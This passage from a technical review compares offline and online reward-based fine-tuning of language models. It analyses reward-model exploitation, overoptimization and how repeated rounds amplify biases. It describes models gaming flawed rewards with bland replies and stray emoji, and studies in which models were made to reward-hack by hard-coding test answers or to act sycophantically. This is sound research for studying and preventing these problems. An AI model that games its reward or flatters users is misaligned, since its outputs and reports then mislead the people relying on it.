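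PPO's short answers could be an exploit, if the training reward model overrated them, or a sign that optimization had stalled. The training reward would help tell these apart, since exploitation should keep raising it while quality falls. In Baheti and colleagues' plot, PPO's validation reward improved for the first 2,000 steps and then rose very slowly, which looks more like stalled optimization. They tried four learning rates, tuned the settings on a single run, and used an adaptive KL penalty that may also have limited the model's improvement. PPO already took about six days, six times as long as the offline methods, so more compute would probably not have helped much.

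The training data were also unequal. The offline methods trained on responses that people had preferred, many of them from a much larger model, while PPO trained only on responses its own model generated. The larger reward model isn't fully independent of the smaller one, since both come from the same project and may share some errors.

Human raters compared responses from several offline models with the preferred responses in the test set. They judged the per-token version of A-LoL safer in 63 percent of cases and less safe in 14 percent. They judged it more helpful in 49 percent and less helpful in 38 percent. These ratings are good evidence that offline training improved the responses, but the raters didn't evaluate PPO, so we can't conclude from them that PPO did worse.

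### An exploit that a fixed dataset made harder

A smaller experiment in the same work gives better evidence for the offline argument. Baheti and colleagues trained a 355-million-parameter model to reply to Reddit comments. The reward was the sum of five automatic scores, each between 0 and 1, for fluency, safety, engagement, predicted chance of upvotes, and use of distinctive words.

PPO raised the total of the five scores from 2.93 to 3.06. Fluency, safety and distinctive words improved, but engagement fell from 0.47 to 0.34 and the predicted chance of upvotes from 0.43 to 0.36. The average length of a reply fell from 14.7 to 5.8, and the share of distinct words across all replies fell from 13.7 percent to 1.2 percent. The model had learned to give generic replies, such as "I'm not sure what you mean," to any comment. The per-token version of A-LoL raised all five scores, for a total of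 3.28, and wrote more varied replies than the starting model.

None of the five scores rewarded relevance enough to keep PPO's replies on topic, so the same bland reply could earn a decent reward for every comment. A-LoL can also favor such replies, but only to the extent that Reddit users had posted them and that they scored above expectation. A-LoL weights each reply in proportion to its advantage, so a stock phrase that makes up a small part of the dataset can't easily dominate the model's replies.

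PPO's total reward was still lower than A-LoL's. More varied replies scored higher, so a policy that optimized the same reward better would have had to abandon some of the bland ones. PPO seems to have become stuck on an easy exploit. The researchers had also reused the PPO settings from the assistant task, where the model was about 20 times larger. Better settings might have avoided this exploit or led PPO to one that scored higher.

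### RAFT and PPO at similar proxy rewards

Dong and colleagues came closest to comparing the methods at equal proxy reward. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on preferred assistant responses, then trained it further with RAFT or PPO, using the same 3-billion-parameter reward model for both. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts held-out preferred responses, so lower is better.

| Model | Proxy reward | Perplexity | Distinct word pairs | Average length |
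|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.77 | 3.78 | 25.0% | 145 |
| PPO, stronger KL penalty | 2.08 | 4.16 | 26.2% | 128 |
| PPO, weaker KL penalty | 2.16 | 4.47 | 26.5% | 125 |
| RAFT, best of 8 | 2.14 | 3.92 | 26.3% | 146 |
| RAFT, best of 32 | 2.29 | 4.03 | 25.8% | 156 |

The third and fourth rows have nearly the same proxy reward, but RAFT's perplexity had risen by 0.14 from the starting model and PPO's by 0.69, so RAFT had stayed much closer to the kind of text people preferred. The share of distinct word pairs was about the same. Perplexity is only a rough guide to quality, however, because a model can become worse at predicting particular human answers while its own answers improve.

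Dong and colleagues found that RAFT balanced reward and perplexity better than PPO only after substantial training, once the reward exceeded 1.85. They note that supervised training changes the model considerably at the start, so PPO may be better if a developer wants only a slight change.

Human raters compared responses to 100 prompts. They preferred RAFT's best-of-32 model 66 times and PPO with the stronger penalty 14 times, with 20 ties. Against PPO with the weaker penalty, they preferred RAFT 44 times and PPO 32 times, with 24 ties, a difference that could easily be due to chance. RAFT's answers were about 25 percent longer than those of the weaker-penalty PPO model, which may have influenced both the raters and the reward model.

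Because of memory limits, the researchers trained PPO with LoRA, which changes only a small set of added parameters, while RAFT updated the whole model. They tried three KL penalty strengths and two learning rates for PPO. Training took 7.05 hours for RAFT with 32 responses per prompt and 8.7 hours for the fastest PPO configuration, so longer training doesn't explain RAFT's better result. RAFT samples new responses in every round, so a fixed dataset can't explain its success either, but non-negative weights or large batches may have contributed.

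In a separate experiment, Dong and colleagues also tracked true reward, using the 3-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. They trained models with RAFT and PPO against two weaker proxy reward models, with 124 million and 1.3 billion parameters. Both methods overoptimized, with the gold reward first rising with the proxy reward and later falling. With the smaller proxy, RAFT reached much higher peaks than PPO in both proxy and gold reward, but its gold reward then dropped significantly. With the larger proxy, RAFT's peaks were only slightly higher than PPO's, and the overoptimization was much milder.

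This is the most informative of the 2023 experiments because it tracks both the learned and the true reward during training. With the same flawed reward model, RAFT reached a higher true reward than online reinforcement learning did, but its true reward also declined if training went on too long. In an earlier version of their work, Dong and colleagues had seen a more obvious failure. The reward model favored emoji and the "#" sign, and RAFT's model soon began inserting them at random in its answers.

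### Random errors in the reward

Dong and colleagues also tested PPO and RAFT with three versions of a noisy reward. All three added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every score. Two also shifted some scores up or down, one for all responses to a prompt together and the other for individual responses. With noise, PPO learned much more slowly and ended with a lower true reward, while RAFT's results changed less.

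This is partly because RAFT uses only the ranking of responses to the same prompt, so raising or lowering all their scores by the same amount has no effect. Noise in individual scores sometimes makes it pick a worse response, but the selected responses are still better than average. PPO uses the size of each score, and the noise also disturbs the value function that PPO trains alongside the model.

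The researchers ran this test without subtracting a constant baseline from the reward, although they say that doing so usually makes PPO more stable. The test also provides little evidence about exploitation because it measures robustness to random noise, which is useful in practice but a different property. A model can learn to produce long answers if the reward model consistently overrates length, but it can't learn to produce responses that random noise will happen to favor.

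### Equal KL divergence and the same preference data

In 2024, Tang and colleagues at Google DeepMind designed a more controlled comparison. An 11-billion-parameter preference model, used as the gold standard, labeled pairs of responses from four public datasets. In the offline runs, a 770-million-parameter policy trained directly on these pairs. In the online runs, a proxy preference model of the same size was first trained on the pairs, then used to judge new responses the policy generated during training. Both kinds of run used the same contrastive loss, IPO. Quality was measured as the policy's win rate against a fixed strong policy on 2,048 prompts, as judged by the gold model.

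Win rates rose and then fell as KL divergence increased, for both online and offline training. At the same KL divergence, the online policies generally had higher win rates. Their peak win rates were also higher on all four datasets, though only slightly on two. Tang and colleagues tried several learning rates, regularization strengths and training lengths for offline training but only one configuration for online training, so uneven tuning is unlikely to explain the online policies' advantage.

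The experiment also confirmed part of the argument for offline training. As online training went on, the proxy preference model became less accurate on the policy's new responses, because those responses moved away from the model's training data. Tang and colleagues think this partly explains why online training eventually overoptimized. The online policies still did better overall, so in this setting the benefits of learning from new responses outweighed the loss of accuracy.

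This result might have come from the contrastive loss rather than the offline data, so Tang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a loss that only raises the probability of the better response in each pair. This is equivalent to reward-weighted training with weights of 1 and 0. Online training again did better, except on a dataset of chatbot comparisons from Chat Arena, where there was little difference and offline training was slightly ahead at larger KL divergences.

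The offline runs took their labels directly from the gold model, so they avoided the reward-model errors that affect real reward-weighted training. They still did not outperform online training, which suggests that avoiding those errors is not enough to make offline training better. The filtered loss did match online training on the shuffled online data described earlier, so most of the difference for this loss seems to come from which responses were available.

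The gap between online and offline training narrowed only slowly as policies grew, and it remained at 11 billion parameters. Better data did not remove it either, at least with the contrastive loss. Offline policies trained on responses from a finished, high-performing online policy improved only slightly on the starting model. Training on responses close to what the starting model would write worked better.

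### How often the responses need to be new

*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) varied how often the model generating the responses was updated to match the model being trained. The experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 1,000 user requests from the WildChat collection, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model. In the offline version, the starting model wrote all the responses. In the semi-online versions, the generator received the latest parameters every 5 or 10 training steps, and in the online version it received them after every step. Each version used DPO to train on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt. Another run used GRPO, an online algorithm.

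GPT-4 judged the results on two benchmarks. AlpacaEval's win rate includes a correction for length.

| Training | AlpacaEval win rate | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.3 | 32.0 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 39.4 |
| DPO, new generator every 10 steps | 81.6 | 61.1 |
| DPO, new generator every 5 steps | 78.7 | 58.5 |
| Online DPO | 83.1 | 62.8 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 59.1 |

Offline DPO gained less than half as much as online DPO on AlpacaEval and about a quarter as much on Arena-Hard. Updating the generator every 10 steps recovered nearly all of the difference. With GPT-4o as a second judge, win rates on AlpacaEval were lower, but offline DPO was still well behind the others.

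Some of the online models' advantage probably came from exploiting preferences that the judges shared with the reward model, although the length correction removes one obvious way to do so. Such exploitation is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because offline training also fell short in a parallel experiment on mathematics. There the reward came from checking the final answer, which is much harder to game than a learned reward model. On the MATH-500 benchmark, accuracy rose from 47.4 percent to 53.7 percent with offline DPO and to between 57.2 and 58.9 percent with the semi-online and online methods.

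The researchers chose each chat model's checkpoint by its length-adjusted proxy reward on held-out prompts. This might have stopped training before serious exploitation began, so the result doesn't show that longer online training would avoid it. But it suggests that a developer with a capable reward model and a sensible stopping rule may give up a large improvement in quality by choosing offline DPO to avoid exploitation.

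How far this applies to reward-weighted training is uncertain, because the offline loss was contrastive. Recent work on reward-weighted training doesn't always include an online baseline. Mukherjee and colleagues compared ReFit with versions of supervised fine-tuning and DPO but left out PPO and GRPO, arguing that neither is a state-of-the-art baseline for learning to ask clarifying questions and that both need token-level reward models.

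### When the data protect against a wrong reward

Offline training sometimes succeeds even when the reward is badly wrong. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) gave offline agents rewards that were zero everywhere or the exact opposite of the true reward. On many benchmark datasets, the agents still learned to perform well and safely. Online agents are usually much more sensitive to reward design.

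Li, Misra and colleagues attribute this to a combination of pessimism and biased data. A pessimistic algorithm treats actions missing from the data as bad, which gives the agent an incentive to stay in situations the data cover. If most of the recorded behavior avoids failure, staying in those situations also avoids failure, so a wrong reward does little harm.

Weighted likelihood training has a simpler version of the same protection, though it involves no planning of this kind. If all responses score equally, training is ordinary imitation, and the resulting model is about as good as the data. If the scores are reversed, filtering by score keeps the worst responses, which may still be acceptable in a carefully selected dataset.

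In the assistant experiment with A-LoL, part of the gain over PPO came from people's choice of responses in the training data. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses, which didn't use the reward model, scored 3.9 points higher than PPO. That is about 40 percent of the 9.6-point gap between PPO and the per-token version of A-LoL. A reward-weighted method that trains on the model's own unselected samples doesn't benefit from this human selection.

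## What happens when the trained model is sampled and reweighted again?

A single round of reweighting limits harm, but that limit no longer holds once the trained model is sampled and its responses are reweighted again. If no weight is more than $C$ times the average, one round can make a response at most $C$ times as likely as before. The second round starts from the new probabilities and can multiply them by up to $C$ again, so the limit after $t$ rounds is $C^t$. For a filter that keeps the top 10 percent, the limit is 10 after one round, 1,000 after three and 10 billion after ten.

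### Several rounds equal one stronger round

Call the starting model $p_0$, and suppose that each round reproduces the weighted distribution exactly. With exponential weights, the first two rounds give

$$p_1 \propto p_0\,e^{r/\beta}, \qquad p_2 \propto p_1\,e^{r/\beta} \propto p_0\,e^{2r/\beta}$$

Each further round adds another $r/\beta$ to the exponent, so

$$p_t(y \mid x) \;\propto\; p_0(y \mid x)\,e^{\,t\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

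Running $t$ rounds at temperature $\beta$ would produce the same distribution as a single round at temperature $\beta/t$. Online reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of strength $\beta/t$ would also produce this distribution if it reached its optimum. Ten rounds therefore have the same target as online training with a penalty one tenth as strong. For rewards with a range of 5, a second round at $\beta = 1$ raises the upper bound on the density ratio from 148 to about 22,000, the same as one round at $\beta = 0.5$.

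How strongly repeated training optimizes the reward depends on both the number of rounds and the temperature $\beta$. Ten rounds at $\beta = 10$ have the same target distribution as one round at $\beta = 1$, so resampling many times at a high temperature doesn't necessarily optimize harder than training once at a low one.

This equivalence assumes unlimited samples. With 1,000 responses to a prompt, a single round at a very low temperature can do no more than put all its weight on the best one. In a series of rounds at higher temperatures, each round after the first draws new responses from a model that already favors high scores, so it can find responses that the first batch didn't contain.

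Best-of-$n$ compounds too. If the starting model's responses are ranked by proxy reward from $u = 0$ to $u = 1$, the best of $n$ responses ranks below a given $u$ only if all $n$ do, which has probability $u^n$. If a model learns this distribution exactly and developers take the best of $n$ responses from it, the probability becomes $(u^n)^n = u^{n^2}$. After $M$ rounds, the result is best-of-$n^M$ from the starting model. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) repeatedly trains a model to imitate its own best-of-$n$, with $n$ as low as 2, to get the effect of a large $n$ with less computation. Developers have a strong incentive to repeat the process because one round makes the model only as good as best-of-$n$ from the starting model, as *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) points out.

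Repetition also removes a practical safeguard, because strong selection no longer needs a huge number of responses. Four exact rounds of best-of-32 are equivalent to best-of-1,048,576 but need only 128 responses per prompt.

### The second round of the 1,000-response example

In the earlier example, 10 of 1,000 responses were bad and the reward model scored those 10 highest. A top-10-percent filter raised their share from 1 percent to 10 percent. If the trained model then writes 1,000 new responses, about 100 of them are bad. These again have the highest scores, so a second top-10-percent filter keeps only those, and the bad share rises from 10 percent to 100 percent.

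The table shows the bad share under other weightings, with exact fitting and scores of 10 for bad responses and 5 for all others.

| Weighting | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 5 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10 percent | 10% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Best-of-32 | 27.5% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Exponential, $\beta = 1$ | 60% | 99.6% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Top half | 2% | 4% | 32% | 100% |
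| The reward itself | 2% | 4% | 24% | 91% |

With mild weights, bad responses still take over, but more slowly. Weighting by the reward itself doubles the odds of a bad response each round, and bad responses are the majority by round seven. Meanwhile, the average proxy reward climbs from 5.05 toward 10, so a developer who watches only that average would think the model was steadily improving.

If the 10 highest-scoring responses had been the best ones, the same arithmetic would have produced a model that gives only the best responses. Resampling makes the responses that the reward model ranks highest more common, so it works well when the reward model is accurate.

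In theory, filtering at a fixed score threshold has no further effect after the first round if the model fits the filtered data exactly, because it then produces only responses that pass. If the filter instead keeps a top fraction of responses, the threshold rises with the model's scores, so every round selects as strictly as the first.

### Why support no longer protects

Once developers sample the trained model, the reweighted responses can include anything the model might generate, rather than only those in the original dataset, and the model rules out almost no responses. Cutting off unlikely tokens during sampling helps less than one might expect, because a long response can be extremely rare even if none of its tokens are unlikely.

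When the trained model is sampled again, only the number of samples limits which responses the reward model scores. A batch of 1,000 will hardly ever contain a response with a probability of one in a million. But a rare response often combines features that are common separately, and training can make each feature more common until the combination appears in a batch.

Suppose a reward model adds a point for each of six habits, such as complimenting the user or inserting an emoji. Each habit appears independently in 10 percent of the starting model's responses, so all six occur together in one response in a million. Each round samples 1,000 new responses from the model and keeps the 10 percent with the highest reward. The model then learns only how often each habit appears in the responses kept.

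| | Frequency of each habit | Responses with all six |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| After round 1 | 36% | 1 in 445 |
| After round 2 | 71% | 13% |
| After round 3 | 100% | 100% |

The first batch almost certainly contains no response with all six habits. The second contains about two such responses and the third about 130, enough to fill all 100 places in the filtered set. If training had stopped after the first round, as it does with a fixed dataset, the model would have written such a response once in 445 attempts, and training would never have reinforced it.

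Responses with all six habits became more than 2,000 times as likely in the first round, although the filter itself can make a response at most 10 times as likely per round. The model learned the habits separately and recombined them. Exact reweighting would have stayed within that limit and taken six rounds to reach the same result.

### A theorem about curated data

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analyze this loop for generative models of any kind. Their motivating case is image generation. Services such as Midjourney offer a user four images for a prompt, the user picks one to enlarge, and the chosen images end up in datasets that can train later models. Each round of their curation model has three steps:

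1. The current model $p_t$ generates $K$ samples.
2. A person or a reward model picks one of them. Sample $y_k$ wins with probability $e^{r(y_k)}/\sum_j e^{r(y_j)}$, which extends the Bradley-Terry rule from two options to $K$.
3. The next model trains by maximum likelihood on the winners.

With exact fitting, the new distribution is

$$p_{t+1}(y) = p_t(y)\,H_t(y), \qquad H_t(y) = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{K\,e^{r(y)}}{e^{r(y)} + \sum_{j=1}^{K-1} e^{r(y_j)}}\right] < K$$

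where the average is over $K-1$ other samples from $p_t$. This is reward-weighted training with a ceiling of $K$ per round, like best-of-$K$. As $K$ grows, $H_t$ approaches an exponential weight with $\beta = 1$, and Ferbach and colleagues observe that $t$ rounds then match reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of strength $1/t$.

Their main lemma concerns the average of $e^r$ rather than of $r$ itself. If $r_{\max}$ is the highest reward within the starting model's reach, then

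$$\mathbb{E}_{p_{t+1}}[e^r] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^r] + \frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{p_t}(e^r)}{e^{r_{\max}}}$$

For instance, let $K = 4$, and let $e^r$ be 1 for half of the samples and 3 for the other half. The average is 2, the variance is 1, and the next round raises the average by at least 0.25. The more the scores differ, the faster the reward rises, whether the differences come from quality or length.

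Štrupl and colleagues prove a similar result for reward-weighted regression on tasks that require a sequence of decisions. Expected return rises in every round as long as the policy still chooses among actions of different value, and the policy converges to the global optimum of whatever reward it is trained on.

With exponential weights, one can also follow the true reward $r^*$. Let $s = t/\beta$ measure the total strength of the reweighting and treat it as continuous. Differentiating the average under $p_s \propto p_0\,e^{s r}$ gives

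$$\frac{d}{ds}\,\mathbb{E}_{p_s}[r] = \mathrm{Var}_{p_s}(r), \qquad \frac{d}{ds}\,\mathbb{E}_{p_s}[r^*] = \mathrm{Cov}_{p_s}(r^*, r)$$

The proxy reward can never fall, because a variance is never negative. The true reward rises only while it is positively correlated with the proxy among the current model's responses. A reward model that ranks the starting model's responses well can therefore raise the true reward for several rounds, then lower it once the remaining differences in score come mostly from the reward model's errors.

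The loop stops changing the model only when all of the model's samples have the same score. Ferbach and colleagues prove that if the starting model gives the highest-scoring set nonzero probability, the loop converges to the starting model restricted to that set. The share of top-scoring samples never falls and approaches 100 percent. The factor $H_t$ depends only on the reward, so samples with equal scores keep their relative proportions. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) extends this line of theory to several models that train on curated synthetic data.

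For a language model, the theorem's limit is therefore the highest-scoring string of all, however strange.

This kind of curation slows down as scores become more alike, because a choice between nearly equal scores is nearly random. Best-of-$K$ doesn't slow down this way because it picks the top scorer even if its lead is 0.001, and a lead that small may well be an error.

### How curation amplified a bias in images

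Ferbach and colleagues also ran the loop on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, such as airplanes and cats. They trained an image generator on its 50,000 training images. In each round, they generated 50,000 new images, selected 2,500 through $K$-way comparisons, and trained the generator on the selection. The reward came from an image classifier with 92.4 percent accuracy.

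In the first experiment, the reward was proportional to the classifier's probability that the image showed an airplane. Over ten rounds, the generator came to produce almost only airplanes, as the theorem predicts.

The second experiment is closer to the problem with learned reward models. The reward was the classifier's confidence in its most likely class, whichever class that was. This rule treats all classes the same, but the classifier is more confident about some than others. The average reward rose in every round, and the class proportions became increasingly unequal. Mixing real images back in kept the proportions roughly even. Three independent runs gave similar results.

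The individual images did not seem to get worse, since precision, which measures how realistic generated images are, rose during the loop. A standard measure of the distance between the generated and real collections got much worse, mainly because the classes were unequal. Gulcehre and colleagues and Dong and colleagues recommend inspecting the selected data, but this might not reveal the bias, because it shows only in the class proportions and each image could look fine on its own.

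### How far real training departs from the theory

The theorems assume exact fitting and unlimited samples. In the RAFT experiments, assuming exact fitting greatly overstates how fast the loop raises reward. The best of 32 responses from the starting model had an average reward of 3.43, which one exact round of training would have matched. Ten exact rounds would amount to best-of-$10^{15}$ sampling from the starting model, but after 10 to 12 actual rounds, the trained model's average on held-out prompts was only 2.29. With 8 responses per prompt, the starting model's best-of-8 averaged 2.48, and the trained model reached 2.14 after 15 to 18 rounds. Part of the gap may come from weaker performance on new prompts.

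The model trained with ReST also lags behind its filtered data. The last filter in the first sampling round kept only translations that scored at least 95 out of 100, but the trained model's translations averaged 77.8. This gap also explains why a second round with fixed thresholds could still raise the reward, which would be impossible if the model had fitted the filtered data exactly.

However, slow progress doesn't rule out exploitation. RAFT still produced stray emoji, and its gold reward eventually dropped. Assuming exact fitting can also understate the danger, because a real model recombines features, as in the example with six habits.

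Assuming unlimited samples overstates the final proxy reward, because a real loop may never sample the highest-scoring response. It also overstates how much variety survives. With unlimited samples, responses with equal scores keep their proportions forever, but a kind of response with a share of 1 in 2,500 will be missing from a random set of 2,500 responses about 37 percent of the time. A model that fits that set exactly will never produce it again. Such losses accumulate even if the reward model scores all responses equally.

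Retraining a model on its own samples without selecting among them should leave it unchanged on average. This roughly fits *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026), which found that supervised fine-tuning on a language model's own output doesn't typically amplify its traits.

### What human raters thought of further rounds

Gulcehre and colleagues provide the most direct human evidence on resampling. A second sampling round raised ReST's average proxy reward from 77.8 to 83.1 on the German-to-English benchmark and added 0.8 points on an internal English-to-Chinese dataset.

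Human raters then saw a source sentence with two translations, one from the supervised starting model and one from a version of ReST, and scored each from 0 to 6. Every version of ReST scored significantly higher than the supervised model. But the versions ranked differently by human score than by proxy reward. Gulcehre and colleagues concluded that one sampling round was best by human judgment, even though the proxy reward kept rising with more rounds.

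They attribute the mismatch to the reward model's poor performance on unfamiliar text. The reward model became less reliable as the translation model moved away from the model that had written the original data, which can happen with more sampling rounds or more filtering steps within a round. They say the lack of a human reference made their reward model more vulnerable to such shifts. Its training data also consisted mostly of good translations.

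The ratings show that a higher proxy reward no longer reliably indicated better translations. They don't show that the second round made translations worse than the supervised model's, and they don't isolate the effect of resampling, because the versions also differed in their filtering steps and loss functions. One version that used a KL penalty and a learned value function received especially high ratings, and Gulcehre and colleagues credit the penalty with preventing overfitting to the reward model.

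They propose fine-tuning the reward model between sampling rounds on human judgments of the latest translations. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) reports an online reinforcement learning experiment in which the reward model was retrained in a similar way. The bias under study still grew rapidly in the first three rounds. By the fifth, it was growing much more slowly, but response quality was also improving much more slowly.

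### One step or many with the same value estimates

Researchers in offline reinforcement learning for control tasks had already encountered a similar problem. They estimate the value of each action from a fixed dataset of recorded actions. They can then improve the policy once, or improve it repeatedly, using the same data each time to estimate the new policy's values.

*Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021) found that a single step works surprisingly well. The method estimates action values for the policy that collected the data, then makes one constrained improvement to that policy. It beat the published results of iterative methods on a large portion of D4RL, a standard set of offline control tasks, and was less sensitive to its settings. In *You Only Evaluate Once*, Goo and Niekum (2021) independently tested an algorithm that estimates values only once. They meant it as a baseline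 for iterative methods to beat, but it was competitive with them and matched or exceeded the best results on some tasks.

The 2021 work on single-step improvement gives two reasons why repetition can hurt. The first is distribution shift. The data contain few examples of the actions that an improved policy is more likely to take, so the value estimates become noisier. The second is that errors persist. An improvement step shifts the policy toward actions with overestimated values, and the next estimate tends to repeat those errors because it comes from the same data.

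The second reason carries over to a reward model that developers reuse in every round. Write the proxy reward as $r = r^* + \epsilon$. After $t$ exponential rounds, the exponent is

$$\frac{t\,r^* + t\,\epsilon}{\beta}$$

When every round uses the same reward model, its error grows exactly as fast as the true reward, so after 16 rounds both count 16 times. If each round used a different reward model with independent errors of equal size, the errors would partly cancel, and their sum after $t$ rounds would grow only like $\sqrt{t}$. After 16 rounds, the true reward would still count 16 times, but the typical error would count only 4 times. Separately trained reward models would help less than this if they shared a preference, such as one for longer responses.

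Distribution shift remains a problem, but in a different form. The reward model scores each new response directly, so the response's value doesn't have to be estimated from old responses. But those scores can become less reliable from round to round, as happened with ReST.

However, repeated improvement had an advantage on randomly collected data in the same 2021 experiments. Random behavior leaves much to improve, and its broad coverage keeps errors in the value estimates smaller.

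In *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?*, Choi, Cho and Hong (2026) compare one large step with several smaller ones. With exponential weights, splitting a step makes no difference if the values are fixed and the fit is exact. But they prove that when the penalty is the squared distance between actions, two steps can reach policies that no single step can.

One experiment on nine simulated walking and running tasks varied the total size of the improvement. For small totals, one step and four steps performed similarly. For medium totals, four steps averaged 79.9 and one step averaged 41.9. For the largest totals, the averages were 41.4 and 19.3. Smaller steps therefore made strong optimization less fragile. It is unclear whether the gain came from measuring each step from the latest policy, because a control that measured all later steps from the first policy did about as well,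 with an average 0.73 points higher.

Results were more mixed for the version that started from advantage-weighted regression, the method most similar to reward-weighted training. Extra steps helped on one dataset of mixed-quality behavior, but on two datasets of expert behavior, the policy collapsed after several steps at a setting where a single step still performed well.

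## How strongly do repeated rounds amplify biases in language models?

Under exact reweighting, a bias grows only if biased responses tend to get larger weights. Let $b(y)$ be 1 if a response has some unwanted feature, such as flattery, and 0 if it doesn't. If $p_t$ is the model's distribution before a round and $w$ is the weight, the share of biased responses after the round is

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_{t+1}}[b] = \mathbb{E}_{p_t}[b] + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{p_t}(b,\,w)}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[w]}$$

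A bias therefore grows in every round if it stays positively correlated with the weight, and stays the same if it is unrelated to the weight. This is consistent with the steady amplification that Ferbach and colleagues proved for curated data. Reward models do favor some biases. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five high-quality reward models and found persistent problems with length, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and overconfidence.

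Two language-model experiments from 2026 come closest to testing the prediction, but neither combined reward-model selection with repeated rounds. One used a reward model to select the responses for a single round. The other trained models on their predecessors' responses for many rounds, without a reward model.

### One round with a reward model selecting

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, fine-tuned open models to have a known fault, then trained them on their own responses to see whether the fault grew. They used four kinds of fault:

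- Reward hacking, which here means gaming a task, for example by hard-coding the answers to test cases.
- Emergent misalignment, a general tendency toward harmful answers that appears after training on narrow bad advice, such as risky financial tips.
- Spurious correlation, in which a model rating restaurant reviews relies on a misleading cue, such as the word "ambiance".
- Sycophancy, in which a model confirms a user's wrong answer to a problem about greatest common divisors.

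Most of the study concerns methods that train a model to agree with itself, but one experiment used an external reward model, the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2. The faulty model generated several responses to each new prompt and then trained by maximum likelihood on the one that Skywork scored highest. This is one round of reward-weighted training in which the highest-scoring response has a weight of 1 and the others have a weight of 0. Africa and Mani ran the experiment on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using five random seeds for each, for a total of 20 runs per fault. As a control, they trained the same four models on a single response per prompt, with no selection.

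| Fault | Reward model selects: runs where the fault became rarer | Mean change (points) | p-value | No selection: runs where the fault became rarer | Mean change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 13 of 20 | −6.2 | 0.263 | 14 of 20 | −7.1 |
| Emergent misalignment | 15 of 20 | −0.5 | 0.041 | 16 of 20 | −0.8 |
| Spurious correlation | 8 of 20 | +1.7 | 0.503 | 8 of 20 | +1.2 |
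| Sycophancy | 2 of 20 | +1.5 | 0.0004 | 6 of 20 | −0.7 |

The p-values are for tests of whether the number of runs with a decrease differs from half of all runs. Only the sycophancy result remains significant after correction for testing four faults. Africa and Mani treat the decreases in reward hacking and emergent misalignment as suggestive, and the result for spurious correlations is null.

The increase in sycophancy was consistent but small, at 1.5 points. In the main experiments, the sycophantic models confirmed wrong answers 78 percent of the time on average before this training, so there was room for a larger increase.

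It is also unclear how much of the increase came from selection. Sycophancy became rarer in 2 of 20 runs with the reward model and in 6 of 20 without selection, a difference that could easily be due to chance (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.24). The runs without selection also used the model's single most likely response, while most of the selection methods chose among random samples. For the other three faults, the results with and without selection are nearly the same, so training on the model's own text probably caused most of the change.

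Selection by the model itself had a larger effect on sycophancy. In one method, the model wrote three responses and kept the one to which it gave the highest average probability per token. Sycophancy fell in only 4 of 27 runs and rose by 4.2 points on average. Compared with the control on matching models and seeds, it rose by 6.7 points, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.062). The change in sycophancy also depended on prior training. Averaged over five methods, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and fell by 0.2 points in the instruction-tuned version.

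Africa and Mani also prove that best-of-$k$ selection makes a fault more common, and increasingly so as $k$ grows, if higher-scoring responses are more likely to show it, and rarer if they are less likely to. They measured this relationship for several of their scoring methods and found it nearly flat in most cases, with the chance of a fault differing by less than 10 points between high- and low-scoring responses. Consistent with this, increasing $k$ from 1 to 16 in a test on reward hacking brought no steady change. They did not include Skywork's scores in these measurements, so we can't tell from these results how strongly those scores favored sycophantic responses.

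They suggest that sycophancy survives this training because sycophantic responses are so uniform, following a rigid template of validation and praise, while reward-hacking responses varied widely. Reward hacking may be more uniform in larger models. With 70-billion-parameter models, it increased in all 10 runs, by 23 points on average, although these runs used the study's other methods and only one seed per setting.

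### Many rounds without a reward model

*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* examines what happens when copying continues for many rounds. Researchers at the University of Chicago gave a model one of seven traits by training it on a small set of examples. The traits included sycophancy, hopelessness, superstitious optimism and a mystical tone that the paper calls "bliss". In each cycle, the latest model answered a set of open-ended prompts, and the researchers trained a fresh copy of the initial model on all the answers. GPT-4o-mini rated the strength of the trait from 1 to 100. The researchers counted a run as amplification if, in the fourth cycle or later, the rating was at least 15 points higher than the first trained model's.

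Traits mostly faded or stayed level over repeated cycles. The bliss trait stayed roughly constant with 250 or 1,000 answers per cycle, and in another test it lasted 20 cycles without growing. Traits did grow in some runs with very little data, but small changes removed the effect. For example, superstitious optimism grew when the first model had trained on 24 examples, but with 26 examples it dropped almost to zero by the sixth cycle. In a parallel test where models wrote free-form documents, traits grew in 12 of 270 runs.

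The researchers then repeated settings that had produced amplification, using new random seeds. The trait grew in 43 of 170 runs when they kept the same first model, but in only 1 of 170 when they retrained that model as well. Growth usually made the text less coherent, and one model ended up writing little except lucky emoji.

DPO gave a different result. Each cycle treated the latest model's responses as preferred and the initial model's as rejected, without a person or reward model judging them. This setup imitates users who always prefer the newest version. When each cycle continued training the latest model, bliss and superstitious optimism grew strongly across many settings, misanthropy grew moderately, and misalignment hardly grew. The responses remained fairly coherent, although their sentences became much shorter.

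When each DPO cycle restarted from the initial model, the traits mostly stopped growing. The one exception used a constant learning rate and a large dataset, and its growth stopped after the second cycle.

### Why copying loses traits

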